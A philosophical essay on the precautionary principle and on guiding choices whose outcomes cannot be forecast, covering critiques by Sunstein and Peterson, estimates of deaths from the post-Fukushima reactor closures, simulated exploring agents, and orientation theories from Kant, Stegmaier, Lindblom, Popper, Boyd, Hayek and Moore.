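The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions have dangers of their own, so a principle that forbids any possibly dangerous step also forbids the precautions. A regulator who delays a drug for two years protects people whom its side effects would have harmed, but others may die in that time because they couldn't get it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. For instance, they notice losses more than missed gains, and dangers that come easily to mind more than obscure ones. But he accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also count the costs and dangers of preventing them.

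The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He took the principle to mean that if two acts could lead to equally terrible outcomes, people should choose the one less likely to do so. He then proved that no complete ranking of acts can satisfy both this principle and some conditions he considered reasonable. One is that people should prefer an act that does better whatever happens. Another is, roughly, that a good outcome can compensate for the risk of a terrible one if that risk is small enough.

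A simplified case shows the conflict. Suppose an operation would restore a woman's sight but add one in a billion to her risk of dying. The principle forbids the operation, and would forbid it however small the added risk. But if some risk is small enough to be worth taking for her sight, she should have the operation at that risk.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's version does not adequately state the principle. He also questioned the assumption that ordinary benefits can always compensate for the risk of a catastrophe, since some people think the two can't be measured on one scale. Peterson's proof counts against anyone who wants to minimise the risk of disaster whatever else is lost, but few defenders of precaution want that.

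Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher known for his work on climate change, limited the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He used conditions that John Rawls had set out for *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

- The choosers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

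Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. These limits answer much of Sunstein's objection, because the rule doesn't apply where a precaution could itself lead to an unacceptable outcome. They also mean the rule rarely applies. A rich country might care little about further economic growth, but a country without reliable electricity cares a great deal about getting it.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), kept a wider principle and added a consistency test. A precautionary rule specifies how serious a harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what people should then do. Steel required that the version used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. If weak evidence of a deadly accident is enough to close a nuclear reactor, then the much stronger evidence that coal smoke kills people is enough to forbid replacing the reactor with a coal plant.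 The government would have to demand more evidence before closing reactors, or find a cleaner replacement. Steel also asked people to choose the least costly precaution that passes the test.

### After Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Every reactor in the country had shut down within fourteen months. Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and the last ones in 2023. Researchers have since tried to estimate how many deaths these precautions caused.

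*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines how higher electricity prices affected deaths in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised their prices, by more in some regions than in others. The paper finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population, or about 4,600 nationally if the effect was the same elsewhere. For comparison, it cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

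In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that deaths on very hot days rose in regions where the government had set stricter electricity-saving targets, mainly because people used less air conditioning. They estimated the toll at several thousand early deaths a year. Both studies measure the effects of using less electricity in overlapping years, so their figures can't simply be added together.

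In Germany the main concern was air pollution. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to pollution.

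Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato (2019) calculated that Germany and Japan could together have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut coal and gas instead of nuclear power. They multiplied the electricity from each fuel by that fuel's average deaths per unit. Their figure is much larger partly because it covers two countries and seven years, and partly because it compares what happened with an ambitious alternative policy.

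These deaths are not recorded on death certificates as caused by the reactor closures, so each figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened without them. Defenders of the German policy point out that Germany first agreed to give up nuclear power about a decade before Fukushima, and that it burned less coal at the end of the 2010s than at the start. Jarvis and his colleagues could answer that it would have burned even less with the reactors running. But their method assumes that wind and solar would have grown just as much in that case, so if giving up nuclear power helped win support for renewables, they have overstated the harm. Japan's government could have closed the reactors and also helped poorer households with their heating bills, so the closures alone did not make those deaths inevitable.

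The estimated deaths also have to be weighed against the accidents that the closures may have prevented. Suppose a serious accident in Germany would kill 10,000 people. The chance of one would have to be above 11% a year for the expected deaths to exceed the 1,100 a year from pollution, and the record of similar reactors suggests it is far lower. This comparison leaves out the loss of land and homes, which could be very large, but the German closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. They would fail Steel's test of consistency, and the argument from ruin would not justify them, because Taleb and his colleagues regarded the risks of nuclear power on a modest scale as local.

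### Agents that never learn

Germany and Japan could observe some of the effects of their caution, but someone who declines every uncertain option may never find out what they missed. This is the problem dan.pandori examined in the simulations entered in the 2026 competition on cluelessness.

In the main simulation, agents choose 500 times among ten projects and a safe option worth zero. About half the projects are harmful, and an agent learns about a project only by trying it. One agent begins with precise probabilities, and the other two begin with imprecise ones. The "defaulter" tries a project only if the project's worst-case estimate is above zero. The "free-picker" follows maximality, which permits any option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution the agent considers, and it picks at random among the permitted options.

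Over 300 runs, the agent with precise probabilities earned 661 on average and the free-picker 670, a difference small enough to be chance. The defaulter earned zero. Its worst-case estimates started below zero, so it never tried anything and never collected the evidence that could have raised them. The free-picker began with eleven permissible options, had fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and had one by the end.

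Another simulation removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values, has equally good evidence for each, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

A final model asks whether it is worth exploring an unfamiliar field. Staying in a familiar one earns 1 per step. The unfamiliar field may earn 2 per step, or it may do harm worth 50 on first contact, after which the agent goes back. If *p* is the probability that the field is good and *T* is the number of steps, exploring is better when roughly

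*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × 50.

With 100 steps, exploring is better only if *p* is above about a third, but with 500 steps, a *p* of 0.09 is enough. An agent who knows only that *p* is between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if she has 500 steps, because exploring is better across her whole range. With 100 steps, she can't tell whether exploring is better, because her range includes values on both sides of a third.

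DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, since his argument gives people no impartial reason to prefer doing nothing either. He also objected that an explorer would have to discover all the considerations that determine whether her actions do good or harm overall, not just some new ones. That could take a very long time, and nobody knows how many steps humanity has left. The essay's human author answered that the disagreement was now a factual one about how much people can learn about long-term effects by acting.

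Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the entire essay, including the argument and the code. The essay's human author chose this line of criticism from several Claude proposed, read the essay and the code, and reproduced the results. The arithmetic of the exploration model is also easy to check by hand.

The assumptions matter more than who wrote the code. No project in the main simulation can end a run, so an agent that tries a harmful one loses a little and moves on. If one of the ten led to permanent ruin, the free-picker would have a one in eleven chance of choosing it on the first step. The exploration model is just as sensitive to the size of the harm. If first contact could cause a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, an agent with 500 steps would need *p* above about 0.91 to justify exploring, and staying at home would be better at every probability in her range.

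People can sometimes reduce that loss by first testing an option on a small scale. The conservationist, for example, can test the moth in a cage before she releases it.

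## What can guide a choice when its outcome cannot be forecast?

After testing the moth in a cage, the conservationist knows enough to take her next step, but she still can't say what the valley will look like in fifty years. Most decisions are like this, and people make them by *orientation*, which means finding a direction for the next step from where they are, without fully knowing the route or where it ends.

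### Finding one's way in the dark

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant made orientation a philosophical topic in his October 1786 essay *What Does it Mean to Orient Oneself in Thinking?* He began with someone who sees the sun and knows it is noon. In Europe the sun is then in the south, but to find east and west from that, she must also be able to tell her left hand from her right. Kant then imagined a miracle that swapped east and west across the whole sky overnight, while the stars kept their pattern. An astronomer who relied only on his eyes would not notice the change and would lose his bearings. He would discover it if he looked at the pole star and also paid attention to the felt difference between his left and right.

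*An Apology for Feeling* (Gadris, 2024) traces this idea to a 1768 essay in which Kant argued that two objects, such as a left and a right glove, can match in every describable respect and still differ. A person therefore needs something besides a description of the world to find her way in it.

Kant's next example is a familiar room in complete darkness. A person who touches one piece of furniture whose place she remembers can work out where the rest is, again because she can tell left from right.

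Kant wanted to know what could take the place of that feeling when people think about things nobody can experience, such as God. He first advised against judging without enough knowledge, because ignorance alone does not lead to error. If a person has to judge anyway, she may go by what he called a *need of reason*, provided the idea she adopts does not contradict itself.

This need does not justify every belief. Kant saw no need to believe in spirits that act on the world, because ordinary causes explain what we observe. He thought belief in God was different. Someone who wants to explain why nature is orderly has to assume an intelligent creator. She could leave that question alone, but she can't avoid the question of how to live. Kant held that morality gives her the goal of a world where people are good and as happy as they deserve to be, and that she must believe in God to regard this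 goal as achievable. He called the belief *rational faith*, compared it to a compass, and denied that it could ever become knowledge.

Goria (2024) points out in *The Enlightened Reflection* that Kant moves from a need to a *right* to rely on it. Thomas Wizenmann objected in 1787 that a man in love with an imaginary beauty can't infer from his longing that she exists. Kant agreed about needs that come from desire, but not about a need that the moral law imposes on everyone. His reply helps only someone who already accepts the goal and agrees that only God could make it achievable.

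Someone in a dark room who takes a wrong turn walks into a wall and learns from it, but she can't discover a mistake about God this way. Kant offered a test of consistency instead. He asked whether one could turn the reason for an assumption into a general principle for using reason, but a false belief can pass that test.

### Footholds under pressure of time

The German philosopher Werner Stegmaier, who wrote *What Is Orientation?* (2019, German original 2008), considers every bearing provisional, whereas Kant's stay fixed. Philosophie.ch's *The Philosophy of Orientation* gives his definition of orientation as finding one's way successfully in a new situation, where people must decide under uncertainty and time pressure.

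Suppose a ranger sees smoke behind a ridge. Stegmaier's main terms describe her position:

- Her *standpoint* is where she sees things from. She is on the east road and is responsible for a campsite.
- Her *horizon* is the limit of what she takes into account, such as this valley and the next few hours.
- Her *footholds* are the clues she relies on for now, such as the drift of the smoke, a camper's phone call and the path of last year's fire.

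None of these clues is conclusive, but together they may be enough for her to choose an evacuation route. Sending cars down the road changes the situation, so she then has to orient herself again. A glossary from HFPO, a foundation devoted to this philosophy, describes courage as the ability to decide on certain footholds and keep to them, even though one could have decided differently.

In a symposium on the book at Syndicate, Bahar Mirteymouri objected that Stegmaier's stress on neutrality overlooks power. She argued that some people can easily step back from their society's assumptions, while others are repeatedly blocked by them. Her example, from the writer Sara Ahmed, is a queer child at a family table. If orientation means restoring composure after a disturbance, the family may restore it by making the child conform. Reinhard Mueller, the book's translator, replied that Stegmaier describes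 how a group's morals exclude people and does not claim that anyone has a neutral standpoint.

Mueller told another contributor, who had found practical guidance in the book, that Stegmaier's philosophy describes what people do when they find their way and is not a guide to living well. The ranger can therefore use it to understand her situation, but not to decide whether to trust the smoke or the caller. She can't use success as her guide either, because she will learn only later whether she succeeded. To choose well, she needs a direction and some way of noticing that she has left it.

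### A walker who keeps re-aiming

Suppose a walker heads for a hut 10 km away but always walks 5 degrees to the left of where she means to go. If she never corrects her course, she passes the hut at a distance of

10,000 m × sin 5° ≈ 870 m.

Now suppose she stops after every kilometre, looks up and re-aims at the hut, still with the same 5-degree error. She starts her last leg a little over 1 km from the hut and passes it at about 90 m. If she re-aims every 100 m, she passes it at about 9 m. Her final miss is smaller because it depends almost entirely on how far she walks after her last look.

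Correcting her course this way works only if she can see the hut. In thick fog, she might stop every kilometre to check a compass that reads 5 degrees wrong, but she would stay on the same wrong line and miss by 870 m however often she checked. She would do better in the fog if the error were equally likely to be to the left or the right on each leg, because ten sideways errors of 87 m would partly cancel, typically leaving her about √10 × 87 ≈ 275 m off. Correction therefore helps most with a constant error, but only if the check does not have the same error.

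### Small changes to what exists

Governments often proceed like the walker. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official who has to deal with inflation. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of each is worth how much of every other, then compare all possible policies, including the abolition of prices and markets. Lindblom called this the *root* method and thought nobody could carry it out for a complex problem.

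Under the *branch* method, which Charles Lindblom also called muddling through, an official whose main aim is to keep prices level considers a few other goals and ignores the rest. She compares a handful of policies that differ only slightly from the present one, picks one, and expects to revise her choice. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* likens this to looking at two nearby branches instead of the whole tree, including its roots.

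Lindblom recommended the branch method because it requires less foresight. An official already knows roughly how the present policy works, so she has to predict only the effects of the change. She can soon compare that prediction with the result and reverse a small mistake. He also thought she could safely ignore many values because other agencies and interest groups would defend them. This argument is weak for long-term consequences, because petrels and people born in the next century can't lobby an official.

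Karl Popper had already made a similar proposal in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He favoured *piecemeal* reform, which changes one institution at a time, over rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. If a government changes its taxes, schools and land law in the same year and incomes then fall, nobody can tell which change caused the fall. Ecologists had this difficulty on Macquarie Island, where the cats and the rabbit virus disappeared at almost the same time. Popper added that a government needs great power to carry out a blueprint and will tend to silence the complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

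Popper also told reformers to fight the worst and most urgent evils, such as hunger and disease, rather than aim for the greatest ultimate good. People can agree that a famine is bad, and can see whether it is ending, even if they disagree about the ideal society. An official who only compares small changes has no such target, and could make many of them without making any overall progress.

### How fast to correct

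John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described action under pressure as a cycle in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. He regarded orientation, the way people interpret what they observe, as the most important part of the cycle. It depends on their culture, training and experience as well as on new information. Boyd also valued speed, and people often take his message to be that the faster side wins because it acts again before its opponent has understood the last move. But if a pilot mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, going through the cycle faster makes him shoot it down sooner.

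Boyd supported his ideas mainly with examples from military history, which can't show how much of a victory was due to the cycle and how much to better weapons or training. His account also fits better where feedback is quick. A pilot sees within seconds whether a turn has worked, but many systems respond slowly, and correcting them frequently can make things worse.

Suppose a shower is at 30°C and a woman wants it at 38°C. She turns the tap every five seconds until the water feels right. Each turn adds 2 degrees, but the change takes 20 seconds to reach her. The water reaches 38°C after 35 seconds, and she stops. By then she has turned the tap seven times but felt the effect of only four, so the temperature keeps rising to 44°C. She should have waited at least 20 seconds after each turn, or allowed for the turns whose effects were still on the way. A conservationist who releases more moths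 every month because the cactus has not yet died back could make the same mistake.

### Predicting the pattern

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that people can make useful predictions about systems too complex to forecast in detail. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and his 1974 Nobel lecture, he distinguished predicting particular events from predicting a pattern, the general kind of order that will form. Someone who knows the rules of a ball game, for example, he wrote, can tell what kinds of moves to expect. To predict the score, she would also need to know every player's attention, strength and breathing at every moment.

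Economists can predict that if a government holds rents well below the market level, more people will look for flats than can find them, but they can't predict which families will go without. Hayek concluded that policymakers should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, and not like craftsmen, who shape each part of an object.

Knowing the pattern is enough to guide a choice when the options lead to different patterns and one is clearly worse. It is less useful when the size of an effect matters. A voter may think protecting current tenants is worth a small shortage of flats but not a large one, and the theory predicts that there will be a shortage but not how large it will be.

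Hayek used this argument against governments that try to direct an economy in detail. It gives less support to the belief that an economy left to itself will turn out well, because that is also a prediction. Refrigerator makers spread CFCs around the world through an ordinary market, and no price reflected the damage to the ozone layer.

### Rules and character

A person can also follow a rule instead of a forecast. G. E. Moore defended this in *Principia Ethica* (1903), although he thought the right act is the one with the best total consequences. He argued that nobody can know those consequences, so a person should always keep a rule that is both generally useful and generally observed, even when breaking it seems better. Breaking such a rule is sometimes right, but she is unlikely to identify those cases correctly, especially if she would gain from breaking it.

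Suppose that keeping a promise is the better choice in 95 cases out of 100. A woman recognises four of the five real exceptions, but she also mistakes a tenth of the ordinary cases for exceptions, or 9.5 on average. When she believes she has found an exception, she is right only 4 times in 13.5, or about 30% of the time. If breaking a promise wrongly does as much harm as breaking one rightly does good, she should keep every promise. Like an investor who divides her money equally, she does better by ignoring information she can't use well.

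The argument is weaker when the stakes are unequal. She does better to act on her judgment if the good done by breaking a promise in a real exception is more than about 2.4 times the harm done by breaking one in an ordinary case. Moore's *always* is therefore too strong for someone who could save a life by missing an appointment.

*Rule consequentialists* give rules a larger role, holding that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker counts the time and effort needed to teach the rules to each new generation, so the best code has to be fairly simple. If two codes have equal expected value, he prefers the one closer to conventional morality. J. J. C. Smart had called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Hooker's code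 reduces this problem by including a rule to prevent disasters, but people need to forecast disasters to follow it.

Settled character can guide people when they can't forecast outcomes. An honest shopkeeper gives the right change without asking what would follow if she didn't, and customers who know this can rely on her. But character may fail when people have least time to think. In a 1973 study, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were already late. The experiment suggests that good intentions are an unreliable guide for someone in a hurry, but it was small and observed each student only once, so it doesn't show that the students lacked good character.

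### Didn't somebody choose the rules by forecasting?

Moore and the rule consequentialists recommend rules because of their effects, which seems to bring back the problem of forecasting. If nobody can foresee all the consequences of keeping one promise, it is hard to see how anyone could foresee the consequences of keeping millions.

A rule such as keeping promises can guide choices about the near future because it draws on past experience. People have kept and broken promises in many societies, and have seen that trade and friendship are difficult without trust. As in a randomised trial, they can learn the average effect without being able to predict a single case. Anyone who follows the rule benefits from this experience without having to repeat it.

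But this record covers only effects that somebody noticed. Keeping promises builds trust between strangers, which makes long-distance trade easier, and trading ships have carried both medicines and plagues. Nobody has measured whether the habit makes the world better over a thousand years. Moore avoided this difficulty by assuming that effects fade with time, but Greaves gives good reason to doubt that assumption. A rule consequentialist can say that her rules have the best *foreseeable* effects, but that leaves the question about the distant future unanswered.

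People who value rules for other reasons can avoid the objection. Kant thought that a false promise is wrong because its maker could not consistently want everyone to act on the same principle, and someone who accepts this can keep her word without considering the distant future. She still needs some foresight to follow many of her rules. If she has promised to look after a neighbour's garden, she must know that the beans will die if she doesn't water them.

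### Where small steps fail

All these methods work badly if nobody can recognise the right direction. More frequent checks won't help a donor who is clueless about the total consequences of her gift. Popper could tell her to relieve suffering she can see, and Moore could tell her to keep to established rules and pursue goods close at hand. Either approach would give her something to do, but it would replace her original goal with a nearer one. Boyd's fighter pilots did not have this problem because they knew what they were trying to win.

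Even when the direction is clear, small improvements can lead to a *local best*, where every small change makes things worse although a distant alternative would be better. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, while their neighbours drove on the right. The government could not have switched gradually by moving a tenth of the drivers each year, so it prepared for several years and then moved everyone at once early on 3 September.

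Lindblom admitted in 1959 that an official might overlook an excellent policy because no series of small steps led to it. Twenty years later, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, he replied to critics that a rapid series of small changes can transform a society sooner than an occasional large one. That is a good reply when each step is at least harmless, but Sweden could not safely have moved its traffic to the right in small steps. Popper could count the switch as piecemeal, since it altered one institution and the Swedes could see how well driving on the right worked next door, but a country considering a change that nobody has tried has no such example to study.

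Small steps can also cross a *threshold*. Suppose farmers around a clear lake use slightly more fertiliser every year. The water stays clear for twenty years, so each increase seems safe. In the twenty-first year, algae take over and shade out the plants that had kept the water clear. Returning to the previous year's fertiliser may not bring the plants back, because established algae can persist at fertiliser levels too low for them to have taken over. Lindblom and Popper relied on small mistakes being reversible, but this one has a large effect that is hard to reverse.

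Hayek has a better answer. Ecologists know that shallow lakes can change in this way, even if they can't say at what level a particular lake will do so. The farmers can use that knowledge of the pattern to stay well below the likely range. Boyd would tell them to look for signs that their picture of the lake is out of date, and there may be some. In an experiment reported in 2011, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake in the American Midwest and detected unusual fluctuations more than a year before its food web had finished changing. But they measured the lake intensively and compared it with an undisturbed one nearby, which few farmers could do.

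The walker has a similar problem if there is a bog 300 m to the left of the direct line to the hut. When she re-aims every kilometre, she passes close to the hut, but partway there she is about 350 m to the left of that line. Re-aiming every 100 m only reduces this to about 320 m. To stay out of the bog, she has to know it is there and watch for it as well as the hut.
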